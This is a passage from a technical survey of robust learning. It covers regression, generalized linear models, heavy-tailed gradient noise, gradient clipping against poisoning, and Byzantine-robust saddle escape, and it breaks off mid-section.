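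Their low-degree bound addresses the condition ε < 1/κ itself. In the hard case, the clean inputs have variance 1/κ along a hidden direction v and variance 1 in all others, and y depends only on the input along v. The adversary adds points with a large variance along v and the opposite correlation with y. For example, suppose κ = 10 and the clean data follow y = 3.16(x·v), so that y has variance 1. One example in 11 is corrupt, and the corrupt points have variance 10 along v and lie exactly on the line y = −0.316(x·v). The pooled inputs then have variance 1 in every direction and no correlation with y, so ordinary least squares returns zero.

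With fewer corrupt points, their correlation with y would have to be stronger than −1, which is impossible. The adversary can hide the relationship this way only if εκ ≥ 1 − ε, or ε ≥ 9.1 percent at κ = 10. Since the third moments agree with those of pure noise too, an algorithm must find v from fourth or higher moments. When ε is well above 1/√d and εκ exceeds a constant, Adil and colleagues show that low-degree methods need about

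min(dε²κ², ε²d²)

examples to tell such data from pure noise. With fewer, an efficient regression method may be unable to do much better than always answering w = 0. This holds even under Huber contamination.

For d = 1,000,000, κ = 100 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 100 million examples, while rescaling the inputs takes about ten billion. Adil and colleagues leave open whether an efficient algorithm can match the lower bound when κ is at most √d. As of December 2026, no later paper appears to have answered this question.

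### Response errors that depend on clean inputs

The 2026 paper *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* considers an adversary between those of TORRENT and Suggala and colleagues. The inputs are clean and Gaussian with identity covariance. Each response is corrupt with probability ε, whatever its inputs are, but the distribution of the corrupt value may depend on x. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that the best possible error is of order

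s(√(d/n) + ε/√log(nε²/d + e)),

where e ≈ 2.718. It goes to zero as n/d grows, even for constant ε. This contradicts a lower bound from 2020, whose proof they found to be incorrect.

With a single input, median regression on the examples with large |x| is enough. A given error in y causes a smaller error in the slope when |x| is large, and the adversary cannot concentrate the corruption on those examples. For a million examples and ε = 0.1, the recommended cutoff is |x| ≥ 2.15, which keeps about 32,000 examples and lowers the error from about 0.10s to 0.05s, ignoring constant factors. If the adversary can choose which responses to corrupt, as in TORRENT's setting, this method loses its advantage and an error of order sε is unavoidable.

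The improvement grows so slowly that reducing the contamination term to a tenth of sε requires nε²/d to be about e¹⁰⁰. In high dimensions the optimal method must also search all directions, and Diakonikolas and colleagues give statistical-query and low-degree evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can improve on the order sε. Clean inputs still help in practice, because ordinary median or Huber regression then reaches error of order sε without filtering.

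### Corruption of single coordinates

All these results treat each example as either clean or corrupt, but in sensor data a fault may affect only one input at a time. *Linear Regression under Missing or Corrupted Coordinates* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2026) lets the adversary change each coordinate in up to a fraction η of the examples. If d = 1000 and η = 0.01 percent, up to 10 percent of the examples may have a corrupted coordinate. A method designed for wholly corrupt examples then has an error of order ηds, or 0.1s.

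For uncorrelated inputs with variance 1, one can instead estimate each coordinate of E[yx] separately with a one-dimensional robust mean. The total error is of order η√d·√(‖w*‖² + s²), which is 0.0045s when ‖w*‖ = s but grows with ‖w*‖. Robust gradient descent normally removes the dependence on ‖w*‖ by working with the residuals w·x − y, which shrink as w improves. Here, a single corrupt input corrupts the residual and therefore every coordinate of that example's gradient. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the dependence on ‖w*‖ in general. Once η reaches about 7/√d, or 22 percent at d = 1000, no method can improve on w = 0 by more than a constant factor. The same bounds hold when the adversary deletes entries instead of altering them, so knowing which entries are bad lowers the best possible error by at most a constant factor.

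## Logistic regression and generalized linear models, 2018 to 2026

Many responses are yes-or-no labels or counts, which linear regression describes poorly. A generalized linear model keeps the score w·x but gives the response another distribution, with a probability or density proportional to

exp(y(w·x) − b(w·x))

times a factor that depends only on y. The function b determines the model. Its derivative b′ is the mean response at a given score, and its second derivative b″ is the variance.

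| Model | Response | b(t) | Mean b′(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, noise variance 1 | any number | t²/2 | t |
| Logistic | 0 or 1 | log(1 + eᵗ) | 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) |
| Poisson | a count | eᵗ | eᵗ |

The usual loss is the negative log-likelihood, b(w·x) − y(w·x) plus a term without w. Its per-example gradient is

(b′(w·x) − y)x,

the predicted mean minus the response, times the covariate. Because a variance is never negative, b′ never decreases. These models are therefore monotone, which means that a higher score never lowers the mean response.

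### Corrupt labels and corrupt covariates

In logistic regression, b′ and y both lie between 0 and 1. Changing a label from 1 to 0 adds x to that example's gradient, whatever w is. For Gaussian inputs with variance 1, an attacker who flips the most damaging 1 percent of labels can shift the average gradient by at most about 0.03, apart from sampling error.

Suppose 100 examples have x = 1, and 73 of them have label 1. The fitted slope is log(73/27) ≈ 0.99, and an example with label 1 has gradient −0.27. If an attacker flips its label, the gradient becomes 0.73 and the fitted slope falls to 0.94. If the attacker also sets x = 1000, the gradient at the old slope becomes 1000, and the fitted slope falls to −0.004. The model then gives both labels about the same probability at x = 1.

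Poisson regression lacks this protection because counts have no upper limit. If 100 examples with x = 1 have an average count of 2.72, the slope is 1, and changing one count to 1000 raises the slope to about 2.54. *regMMD* (2025) gives a milder example from real data. In its Poisson model of ozone levels based on temperature, wind and solar radiation, a single reading above 150 noticeably changes the fitted coefficients.

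### Vanishing curvature

The matrix E[b″(w·x)xxᵀ] describes the curvature of the risk. In logistic regression, b″ is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of label 1. The value of b″ is 0.25 when the score w·x is 0, 0.0066 when it is 5, and 0.000045 when it is 10. When w is large, most scores are far from 0, and a small change in w hardly affects the predictions.

For independent Gaussian inputs with variance 1, the smallest curvature m is 0.25 at w = 0, about 0.14 when ‖w‖ = 1 and about 0.0012 when ‖w‖ = 10. With a gradient error of 0.1, the distance to the optimum is guaranteed to be at most 0.1/m. This bound is about 0.7 if the parameters are restricted to a ball of radius 1, and about 80 for a ball of radius 10, where it is useless because it exceeds the ball's diameter. If the parameters are unrestricted, m is zero. If a hyperplane separates the two classes perfectly, the risk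 has no minimizer, because lengthening a separating w always lowers the loss.

### Two theorems from 2018

Prasad and colleagues bound the distance between the estimated and true parameters. They assume that clean labels follow the logistic model, that the covariates have bounded eighth moments, and that w lies in a bounded set. If Huber contamination affects both covariates and labels and ε is below a constant, robust gradient descent reaches an error of order √(ε log d) with unlimited data and fixed curvature. At ε = 0.01 and d = 1000, this is 0.26, ignoring constants.

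Their theorem for generalized linear models in general also requires that the predicted means have bounded eighth moments around their true values. Poisson regression can violate this condition, because bounded eighth moments of x do not ensure finite moments of e^(w·x).

The theorem in the Sever paper bounds the excess loss instead, and the clean labels can follow any distribution. Diakonikolas and colleagues assume that the covariates have a mean square of at most 1 in every direction and that at most a share of order δ of them lie within distance δ of any hyperplane, where δ is about ε^(1/4). Under strong contamination of whole examples, the excess hinge loss is of order ε^(1/4), and the excess logistic loss is larger by a factor of √log(1/ε).

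The exponent 1/4 comes from balancing two errors. Logistic and hinge gradients are never longer than x, so σ is at most of order 1 at every w. If the search covers a ball of radius r, the result for convex losses gives an excess loss of order r√ε. But the best w may lie outside the ball. Shrinking that w to length r can raise the hinge loss only on examples where the shrunken w satisfies |w·x| ≤ 1, and by at most 2. These examples lie within 1/r of a hyperplane, so they make up a share of order 1/r. Choosing r = ε^(−1/4) makes both errors of order ε^(1/4).

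The bounded gradients also explain why about d/ε examples are enough here, up to a logarithmic factor, while Sever's theorem for squared loss requires d⁵/ε². A single bound on the covariates limits the spread of the gradients for every w.

The two guarantees differ greatly in strength. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, the Sever bound is 0.32 for hinge loss and 0.68 for logistic loss. The model w = 0 has a logistic loss of 0.69, so the logistic bound guarantees almost nothing. With uncorrelated covariates of variance 1, a parameter error of 0.26 implies an excess logistic loss of at most 0.009. Sever's theorem has the advantage of not requiring a correct model, but its hyperplane condition is restrictive. If the inputs are word counts from emails, every email without a given word lies exactly on a hyperplane, and most words are absent from most emails.

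Prasad and colleagues tested robust gradient descent on linearly separable synthetic data. To create outliers, they flipped the labels of one class and multiplied the covariates by d². As d grew, ordinary logistic regression misclassified nearly all clean test examples, and a support vector machine misclassified about half. The error of robust gradient descent grew in proportion to ε. Norm pruning would also have found these outliers, as in their regression test.

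### Trimmed maximum likelihood

Awasthi, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models*, analyzed a method that extends the idea of TORRENT beyond linear regression. It discards the εn examples with the largest responses in absolute value and starts from w = 0. It then alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the (1 − 2ε)n examples to which the current model assigns the highest likelihood.
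2. Refit the model to them by maximum likelihood.

The method stops when the average log-likelihood barely improves. It may miss the best subset, but any such stopping point is provably close to w*.

The proof bounds the effect of the corrupt examples that survive trimming. Let Δ = w* − w at the stopping point. The clean examples pull w toward w* with a strength of order ‖Δ‖² along Δ. The surviving corrupt examples can oppose this only through the sum, over those examples, of the residual times x·Δ. Their residuals are limited, because otherwise the method would have trimmed them and kept clean examples that it discarded. If only the labels are corrupt, x·Δ is limited too. For covariates with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, this sum is of order ε log(1/ε)·‖Δ‖ in linear regression, so ‖Δ‖ is at most of order ε log(1/ε).

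| Model | Order of the error | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, noise standard deviation s | sε log(1/ε) | 0.046s |
| Logistic | ε log(1/ε) | 0.046 |
| Binomial, m trials per example | ε√(log(m/ε)·log(1/ε)/m) | 0.0065 for m = 100 |
| Poisson | ε·exp(√log(1/ε)) | 0.086 |

These errors are close to the best possible order, ε, when m and s are fixed. Achieving them requires about d/ε² examples, or ten million when d = 1000 and ε = 0.01.

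If the covariates are corrupt too, x·Δ can be arbitrarily large and the proof fails. Awasthi and colleagues repair the proof by filtering the covariates first, as Pensia, Jog and Loh had done for regression. The rates stay the same, but the user has to know the covariance of the clean covariates, which isn't necessary when only the labels are corrupt. In 2023 Ioannou and colleagues asked whether any estimator for generalized linear models could beat √ε under Huber contamination, although the theorem of Awasthi and colleagues had already shown that one can when the covariates are light-tailed and their covariance is known.

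Das and colleagues write that the method has no guarantee on its running time, but the theorems do bound the number of refits, each of which is a convex problem. For logistic regression the bound is of order 1/ε², or 10,000 at ε = 0.01. For Poisson regression it is of order dn/ε², or 10¹⁴ at the same ε with ten million examples and d = 1000. The Poisson bound is polynomial, but a user can't estimate the program's running time from it.

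### Faster algorithms and weaker assumptions

Jambulapati and co-authors showed in 2021 that a nearly linear-time algorithm can reach an error of order √ε when the covariates are corrupted. According to Awasthi and colleagues, however, the 2021 analysis needs b″ to stay between two positive constants, which excludes Poisson and logistic regression.

In 2026, Das and colleagues removed this restriction for Gaussian covariates with identity covariance. In their model, the response is a known curve applied to w·x, plus noise, and the curve need not be monotone. For logistic, probit and tanh curves, among others, their algorithm reaches an error of order σ√ε, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. It uses about d examples and runs in time roughly proportional to the size of the data. A robust eigenvector computation gives a starting point with error of order ε^(1/4), and robust gradient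 descent on the squared loss then refines it.

The theorem assumes noise with the same variance at every x. A label that is "yes" with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which changes with x. So the theorem as stated covers measurements of a logistic curve with constant-variance noise, but not ordinary logistic regression.

| Guarantee | What may be corrupt | Main condition | Order of the error | Running time |
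|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues, logistic | covariates and labels | bounded eighth moments | parameters: √(ε log d) | polynomial |
| Sever, logistic | covariates and labels | few points near any hyperplane | excess loss: ε^(1/4)·√log(1/ε) | polynomial |
| Trimmed likelihood, logistic | labels only | light-tailed covariates | parameters: ε log(1/ε) | polynomial |
| The same after filtering | covariates and labels | light tails, known covariance | parameters: ε log(1/ε) | polynomial |
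| Das and colleagues | covariates and responses | Gaussian covariates, constant noise variance | parameters: σ√ε | nearly linear |

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) replaces the ε^(1/4) rate for excess loss with one that depends on ‖w*‖. If the loss is convex and changes no faster than the score, and the covariates have standard deviation at most σ in every direction, an ε fraction of the examples contributes at most about σ‖w*‖√ε to the average loss. The error is then about 0.1 when ε = 0.01 and σ = ‖w*‖ = 1. If ‖w*‖ can be arbitrarily large, restricting the search to a ball gives the ε^(1/4) rate again.

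As w grows, the logistic curve approaches a step, and in the limit the label depends only on which side of a hyperplane x lies. The natural measure of error is then the share of misclassified examples. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) handles corrupt features and labels when the clean inputs are uniform on {−1, 1}^d. In general, a randomized classifier can achieve a misclassification rate of ε plus an arbitrarily small amount, which is the best possible, but the first algorithm to do so is not known to be efficient. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026) looks for efficient algorithms in a setting where the learner also receives fresh, uncorrupted inputs without labels.

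### Matching distributions instead of filtering gradients

Kang and Kang (2026), in *Robust and Sparse Generalized Linear Models for High-Dimensional Data*, use a loss that limits each example's influence without filtering any gradients. They start from the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions based on a bounded measure of similarity K:

E[K(z, z′)] − 2E[K(z, t)] + E[K(t, t′)].

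Here z and z′ are examples drawn from the model, t and t′ come from the data, and the expression is the square of the distance. They choose w to make this expression small and add a lasso penalty, which sets many parameters to zero. The full version compares all pairs of examples, so its running time grows with n². A linear-time version compares each observation only with the model's prediction for the same x.

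For logistic regression, the linear-time loss reduces to (y − p)², apart from constants. Its gradient contains the factor p(1 − p), which is nearly zero for an extreme misclassified point. In the example with one corrupt point at x = 1000, the best unpenalized slope is 0.98, almost the same as on clean data. But the loss is not convex and has another local minimum at a slope of about −0.0025, next to the ordinary logistic fit. A search that starts from that fit, as theirs does, would stay at that minimum if its steps were too small.

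Their logistic simulations used 100 examples and 100 or 200 covariates. The true parameter was 1 for ten covariates and zero for the rest. They corrupted 5 or 10 percent of the examples in four ways: replacing two of the ten relevant covariates with values near 20, replacing all ten, replacing all ten and flipping labels in the same examples, or replacing all ten and flipping labels in different examples. The table gives the average percentage of clean test examples misclassified over 50 repetitions, with 100 correlated covariates and 10 percent contamination.

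| Method | No corruption | Two covariates replaced | All ten replaced | All ten replaced, same labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 13.3 | 12.3 | 43.1 | 44.3 |
| Trimmed logistic regression | 16.2 | 16.3 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| Discrepancy, full version | 13.8 | 12.9 | 43.5 | 44.9 |
| Discrepancy, linear-time version | 14.5 | 12.9 | 12.7 | 17.3 |

Only the linear-time version did better than the lasso under heavy corruption, although Kang and Kang describe both of their versions as resilient. With all ten covariates replaced, the full version had a squared parameter error of 9.8, close to the 10 that would result from setting every parameter to zero. It made about 11 errors in selecting covariates, which they count as a strength, although a model that selects nothing makes ten. With uncorrelated covariates, the linear-time version's advantage over the lasso in the same test shrank to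 32.1 percent against 38.7 percent.

The outliers were also easy to detect. Ten covariates near 20 give a vector of length 64, while a clean one has length about 10, so pruning by norm would have removed them. *Robust estimation in generalized linear models based on the normal quantiles* (2026) tests its own estimator under harder conditions, though with only five covariates. Its Poisson simulations set the false counts to the values that maximize that estimator's error.

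## Heavy-tailed noise compared with adversarial corruption, 2018 to 2026

Uncorrupted data also contains extreme values when it comes from a heavy-tailed distribution, which has only a few finite moments. Prasad and colleagues mention financial and large biological data sets as examples, and their 2018 paper has a separate gradient estimator for this case.

On heavy-tailed data, the plain average usually works but occasionally fails badly. Suppose each value is 10,000σ with probability one in 100 million and 0 otherwise, which makes the variance σ². About one in 10,000 samples of 10,000 values contains a nonzero value, and the average is then off by σ. With Gaussian data of the same variance, the error exceeds just 0.039σ about once in 10,000 samples. Robust estimators for heavy-tailed data therefore aim to keep the error small even when the permitted failure probability δ is tiny. An adversary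 can ruin the plain average every time, so the first aim under adversarial corruption is to bound the error at all.

Prasad, Balakrishnan and Ravikumar (2019) point out in *A Unified Approach to Robust Mean Estimation* that under heavy tails the goal is to estimate the mean of the whole distribution, including its extremes, whereas under contamination it is to estimate the mean of the clean part only. Deleting genuine extreme values therefore biases the estimate.

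| | Heavy tails | Strong contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the extremes | chance | an adversary who has seen the sample |
| Error of the plain average | up to √(Tr Σ/(nδ)) | unlimited |
| Best possible error, up to constants | √(Tr Σ/n) + √(‖Σ‖log(1/δ)/n) | √(Tr Σ/n) + √(‖Σ‖ε) |
| Required probability of success | 1 − δ | 9/10 |

### Median of means

For heavy tails, Prasad and colleagues estimate each gradient in three steps:

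1. Split the n per-example gradients into 1 + ⌊3.5 log(1/δ)⌋ blocks of equal size, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.
2. Average the gradients in each block.
3. Return the geometric median of the block averages.

For δ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, there are 17 blocks of 588 gradients. In one dimension, a block average has a standard deviation of at most 0.041σ. By Chebyshev's inequality, it misses the true mean by more than three times this bound, or 0.12σ, with probability at most 1/9. The median of the block averages can miss by more than 0.12σ only if at least nine of the 17 averages do, which happens less than three times in 100,000. For the plain average, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only an error of 1.8σ at that failure probability.

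In d dimensions the error is at most 11√(Tr Σ·log(1.4/δ)/n). The confidence term, log(1.4/δ), multiplies the total variance, Tr Σ, whereas in the best possible rate the confidence term is added separately. With 1000 uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1, the two rates, ignoring constants, are 0.68 and 0.34.

Prasad and colleagues tested robust gradient descent on linear regression with 128 parameters and heavy-tailed Pareto noise. It had a smaller parameter error than least squares, ridge regression, the lasso and two earlier robust methods, even with 12 examples per parameter. Its advantage shrank as the tails became lighter. The researchers could also choose settings by the ordinary average loss on held-out data, which would be unsafe if an adversary had corrupted those data.

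An adversary can defeat this estimator with nine examples, or 0.09 percent of the data. Placing one sufficiently extreme gradient in each of nine blocks gives the adversary control of a majority of the block averages, which is enough to move the geometric median arbitrarily far. Forming the blocks at random after the corruption helps little, because 20 planted examples still land in at least nine blocks more than 99 percent of the time.

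More blocks would help, because most blocks stay clean if there are more than 2εn of them. At ε = 0.01, that means over 200 blocks of fewer than 50 examples each. With 1000 coordinates of variance 1, each block average is then about 4.5 from the true mean, and corrupting nearly half the blocks can shift the geometric median by a distance of that order.

*Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* replaces the geometric median with a spectral filter on the block averages. The number of random blocks is of order εn + log(1/δ), and the error is of order

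√(Tr Σ/n) + √(‖Σ‖ε) + √(‖Σ‖log(1/δ)/n),

or 0.44 in the same case. Working with blocks has a disadvantage on Gaussian data with identity covariance, where the error remains of order √ε although filtering individual points gives about ε√log(1/ε).

### How ε corresponds to δ

Replacing ε with log(1/δ)/n makes the two best possible rates in the table identical. At δ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, log(1/δ)/n is 0.00046, or 4.6 of the 10,000 examples.

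Counting the extreme points that occur without corruption explains the match. Along any fixed direction, at most a fraction log(1/δ)/n of a distribution with variance σ² lies more than σ√(n/log(1/δ)) from the mean. In the example, this cutoff is 47σ, the expected number of points beyond it is at most 4.6, and with probability at least 99 percent there are no more than 12. The sample therefore resembles a well-behaved one with about log(1/δ) added outliers. A filter that can handle slightly more than εn outliers can also handle these, which is why the two terms add up in the error above.

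### Adversarial robustness implies robustness to heavy tails

Cherapanamjeri and Lee proved in November 2024 that any deterministic estimator that withstands adversarial corruption, whether or not it uses filters, also works with high probability on independent heavy-tailed data. The theorem covers mean estimation, regression and covariance estimation.

Suppose an estimator gives an acceptable answer with probability at least 9/10 after an adversary replaces εn examples. Call a clean sample safe if the answer stays acceptable however the adversary replaces εn examples. A clean sample is then safe with probability at least 9/10. The adversary could turn a safe sample into any sample that differs from it in at most εn examples, so the estimator succeeds on those samples too.

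Isoperimetric inequalities, which limit how small the neighborhood of a large set can be, show that the samples far from every safe one have a total probability of at most 2e^(−ε²n). For example, if a fair coin is tossed 10,000 times, about 90 percent of the possible outcomes have at most 5,064 heads. Changing up to 1,000 tosses in these outcomes can produce any outcome with at most 6,064 heads. Any larger number of heads is more than 21 standard deviations above the average.

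With ε = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the failure probability falls from one in ten to below 10⁻⁴². If 5 percent of the data are corrupt, an estimator built to tolerate 10 percent still fails with probability at most 3 × 10⁻¹¹ because of its unused tolerance.

The argument is weaker for small ε. The correspondence suggests a failure probability near e^(−εn), but the theorem gives 2e^(−ε²n). At ε = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the first is e^(−100) and the second is 0.74, which is too large to be useful. Cherapanamjeri and Lee therefore claim optimality only when ε is a constant and δ is exponentially small in n. They also restrict the result to deterministic estimators, because an algorithm that fails 5 percent of the time because of its own random choices can satisfy the definition of adversarial robustness but never exceed 95 percent reliability. The spectral filter with a random threshold therefore needs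 the separate analysis in *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability*.

### The converse fails

Median of means shows that an estimator for heavy tails can fail against an adversary. One could try to repair such estimators with a black-box reduction, a preprocessing step that transforms the corrupted data and passes the result to the estimator. The reduction must work with every optimal estimator for heavy tails.

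Cherapanamjeri and Lee prove that such a reduction must itself remove most of the outliers or make them harmless, as adversarially robust algorithms already do. At ε = 0.1, at least 99 percent of the points it outputs must have a mean near the true one and a bounded variance in every direction, but an adversary can ensure that no more than 90 percent of the corrupted data have these properties.

The proof uses an estimator designed to work on heavy-tailed data but fail under adversarial corruption. It computes a good robust mean, finds the direction in which the data spread most, and moves the mean along that direction by √(log(4/δ)/n) times the spread. The measure of spread gives exponentially less weight to the most extreme points. In a heavy-tailed sample, large values are rare enough for this spread to stay bounded, so the deliberate error is no larger than the optimal rate allows. A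 large group of planted points can increase the spread and make the estimate useless. A second version moves the mean in the opposite direction, and both estimates can be accurate only if the spread is small.

This rules out a universal repair, but a method designed around one particular estimator could still succeed. Heavy-tailed problems could also still have faster algorithms than adversarial ones, which Cherapanamjeri and Lee consider likely.

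### Gradient clipping

Median of means needs many gradients at each step. Clipping is simpler and already common in deep learning, where its usual purpose is to stop occasional huge gradients from destabilizing training. It replaces a gradient g by

g·min{1, c/‖g‖},

which shortens any gradient longer than c and preserves its direction.

Clipping each example's gradient limits the effect of extreme inputs, but the Huber loss does not. In the earlier regression with 99 clean points and one corrupt point at x = 1000, the Huber loss gave a slope near zero instead of 2. With per-example clipping at c = 1, the corrupt point contributes at most 1 to the total gradient, and gradient descent converges to a slope of 1.99.

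Raising the clipping level c reduces the bias from clipping but gives corrupt gradients more influence. If clean gradients have a mean squared length of at most M², clipping shifts their average by at most M²/c. If a fraction ε of the gradients is corrupt, they contribute at most εc to the overall average. The two bounds are equal at c = M/√ε, where each is M√ε, the familiar rate.

If only the average of a batch is clipped, an attacker can still largely determine the direction of the step with one planted gradient. In a batch of 100, a planted gradient of length 1,000,000 makes the average about 10,000 long and nearly parallel to the planted gradient. Clipping shortens this average but doesn't change its direction.

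In *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping*, Nobile and Grohs (2026) clip each example's gradient separately and prove that this achieves an optimal convergence rate under heavy-tailed noise. They describe the common practice as clipping once, after combining all the gradients for a step. In their experiments, per-example clipping outperformed ordinary clipping for an image classifier, even after accounting for the extra computation. For a language model with 124 million parameters, they found that clipping each minibatch's gradient before combining several of them could improve training with almost no overhead.

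Their rule was not designed for an adversary and is unsuitable against one. With two finite moments, it limits the k-th gradient in a batch to length M√k. If the last 100 of 10,000 gradients are corrupt, they can shift the average by about M, ten times as much as under the fixed limit M/√ε.

### Clipped descent with corrupted gradients

In *Last-Iterate Convergence of Clipped SGD with Linear Decay*, Jiang, Bai and Li (October 2026) proved a bound that covers both heavy-tailed noise and adversarial corruption. They assume a convex risk R with curvature at most L, and a starting point within distance D of the minimizer w*. Each of T steps uses one gradient, and the step size falls linearly. The noise in a clean gradient g satisfies E‖g − ∇R(w)‖^p ≤ M^p for some 1 < p ≤ 2. The adversary sees each clean gradient before deciding whether to replace it, and can replace at most q gradients in total.

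Let Γ = log(8/δ) + q. With the right clipping level and step size, the final parameters have an excess risk of at most

1024·LD²·Γ/T + 256·MD·(Γ/T)^((p−1)/p)

with probability at least 1 − δ. One more corrupted gradient therefore raises the bound exactly as much as dividing δ by e ≈ 2.72.

Setting q = εT and p = 2 turns the second term into

256·MD·√(log(8/δ)/T + ε),

which approaches order MD√ε as T grows. For T = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the square root is 0.026 without corruption and 0.103 with 1 percent of the gradients corrupt. The clipping level has to fall from 39M to 9.7M, provided both exceed the minimum of 4LD that the theorem requires. A level chosen for honest noise alone would thus be about four times too high. Jiang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on the second term by more than a constant factor over all problems that meet their assumptions.

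The constants limit the theorem's practical value. The starting point already has an excess risk of at most LD²/2, and the first term is smaller than that only if Γ/T is below 1/2048. The bound is therefore not useful once more than about 0.05 percent of the gradients are corrupt, though the algorithm may do much better than its bound.

A more basic limit is that M measures the noise over all coordinates at once. With 1000 uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1, M is at least 31.6, so M√ε is at least about 3.2 at ε = 0.01. The spectral filter's rate depends on the largest variance in any one direction and is 0.1 here. The lower bound is consistent with this because its hard cases are one-dimensional, where the two measures agree. Clipping has the same weakness as norm pruning because it uses only the length of each gradient.

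### Evidence from deep learning

Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether gradient noise in neural networks is heavy-tailed. Simsekli and colleagues proposed in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) that the noise follows an α-stable distribution. These distributions are Gaussian at α = 2 and have infinite variance for smaller α. In a follow-up, *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), they reported strongly non-Gaussian noise in every configuration tested and found that larger minibatches hardly changed the estimated α. Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues, in *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?* (2019), presented heavy-tailed noise as one reason plain stochastic gradient descent does poorly on attention models, and showed that clipping helps.

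The main objection to the evidence for heavy-tailed noise is that it may reflect differences between a gradient's coordinates rather than noise between minibatches. *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients* (2022) applied formal tests and found power-law tails across the coordinates, but usually not in the minibatch noise. Pooled coordinates with very different scales can look heavy-tailed even if the noise in each is Gaussian. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) instead attributes the poor performance of plain gradient descent on text to rare words, which together make up much of the data and which the model learns slowly.

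Work from 2026 has not settled the matter. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) reports heavy tails in the training of a small language model, using the 2019 estimation method. *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) estimates that, within a single model of 287 million parameters, α was near 2 in the attention matrices but 1.18 to 1.27 in one feed-forward matrix in each block. These estimates pool coordinates, so the objection from 2022 applies to them.

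Tong, Ikeda and Kawasumi (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for SGD under β-Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise*, say the shape of the tails is still debated. They note that on a finite training set, the noise at any fixed w takes finitely many values, so its variance is finite. They assume tails like those of a lognormal distribution, which produce large extremes even though every moment is finite. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) lists two more possible causes of apparent heavy tails, which are noise that grows with the state of the network and the uneven frequencies of words.

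How heavy the tails are affects robustness to contamination as well as convergence speed. If only moments up to p = 1.2 are usefully bounded, the factor √ε in the theorem of Jiang and colleagues becomes ε^(1/6). At ε = 0.01, the factor rises from 0.1 to 0.46, because the adversary can hide corrupted gradients among larger extreme values in the honest ones.

### Clipping against poisoning

Per-example clipping works best against an attack that relies on a few very large gradients. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) found that a small clipping level made a targeted attack with a single poisoned example succeed much less often.

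Mislabeled examples often have gradients of ordinary length, which clipping leaves unchanged. *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) cites a 2020 result that clipping parameter gradients does not effectively counter wrong labels. In a linear model, this clipping is equivalent to using a different loss that still lets outliers influence the fit. The 2020 work recommended limiting the gradient with respect to the predicted probabilities instead, so that badly misclassified examples have little effect.

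A low clipping level also shortens honest gradients, including those of rare but correct examples. Clipping that works well against existing attacks may still fail against new ones. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) found that clipping made many poisoning attacks much weaker, then adapted an attack to withstand clipping.

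## Nonconvex objectives, 2018 to 2026

Sever's theorem covers nonconvex risks but guarantees only an approximate critical point. Such a point may be a poor local minimum or a saddle, where the risk rises in some directions and falls in others. Corrupted data can influence which of these points the optimizer reaches.

Consider the function

f(x, y) = x²/2 − y²/2 + y⁴/4,

whose gradient is (x, −y + y³). It has minima at (0, 1) and (0, −1), where f = −0.25, and a saddle at the origin, where f = 0. Exact descent with a small step size leaves the saddle from any start with y ≠ 0, since every step near it moves y further from zero.

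If the gradient estimate can be off by 0.1, which is σ√ε for σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, an adversary can stop descent from making progress in y. When |y| is below about 0.101, the slope in y is smaller than this error, so the adversary can cancel it and make the estimate (x, 0). Descent then brings x to zero and leaves y unchanged. Starting from y = 0.1, it ends at a value of −0.005, which is 0.245 above the minimum. On the convex function x²/2 + y²/2, the same error leaves descent at most 0.005 above the minimum.

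The adversary can also choose which minimum descent reaches. At y = 0.05 the slope is −0.05, and an error of +0.1 reverses its sign, so y falls through zero and continues toward −1. Both minima of f are equally good, but adding 0.05y to f makes the one near y = 1 worse by 0.1. Exact descent from y = 0 would then reach the better minimum, but an error of −0.1 can send it to the worse one.

A fixed set of corrupt examples can have this effect even if the attacker cannot control individual steps. If 1 percent of the examples have the loss 100y², the average slope in y near the saddle changes from −y to about −0.99y + 2y = 1.01y, which turns the saddle into a minimum. For |y| up to 0.05, the corrupt gradients have norm at most 10 and add at most 1 to the variance, which is too small to trigger a spectral filter set for σ = 1.

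### Escaping saddles with corrupted workers

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, described this problem and proposed a defense. In their setting, m worker machines hold n examples each and send gradients to a central machine. A fraction α of the workers are Byzantine, meaning they can send anything, coordinate with each other, and change their behavior at every step. This adversary has more freedom than one who must choose the corrupt examples before training begins.

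A tiny random nudge is enough to leave a saddle point when gradients are exact, but when they are inexact, the nudge must move the parameters out of the region where the adversary can cancel the slope. Yin and colleagues calculate the chance that a nudge fails when the risk equals x²/2 − λy²/2 near the origin. For λ = 1 and a gradient error of 0.1, a nudge drawn uniformly from a disc of radius 0.1 always fails. At radius 0.2 it fails 61 percent of the time, and the chance that ten independent nudges all fail is 0.7 percent.

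Their algorithm, ByzantinePGD, therefore makes several large nudges. Let Δ be a bound on the error of the robust gradient.

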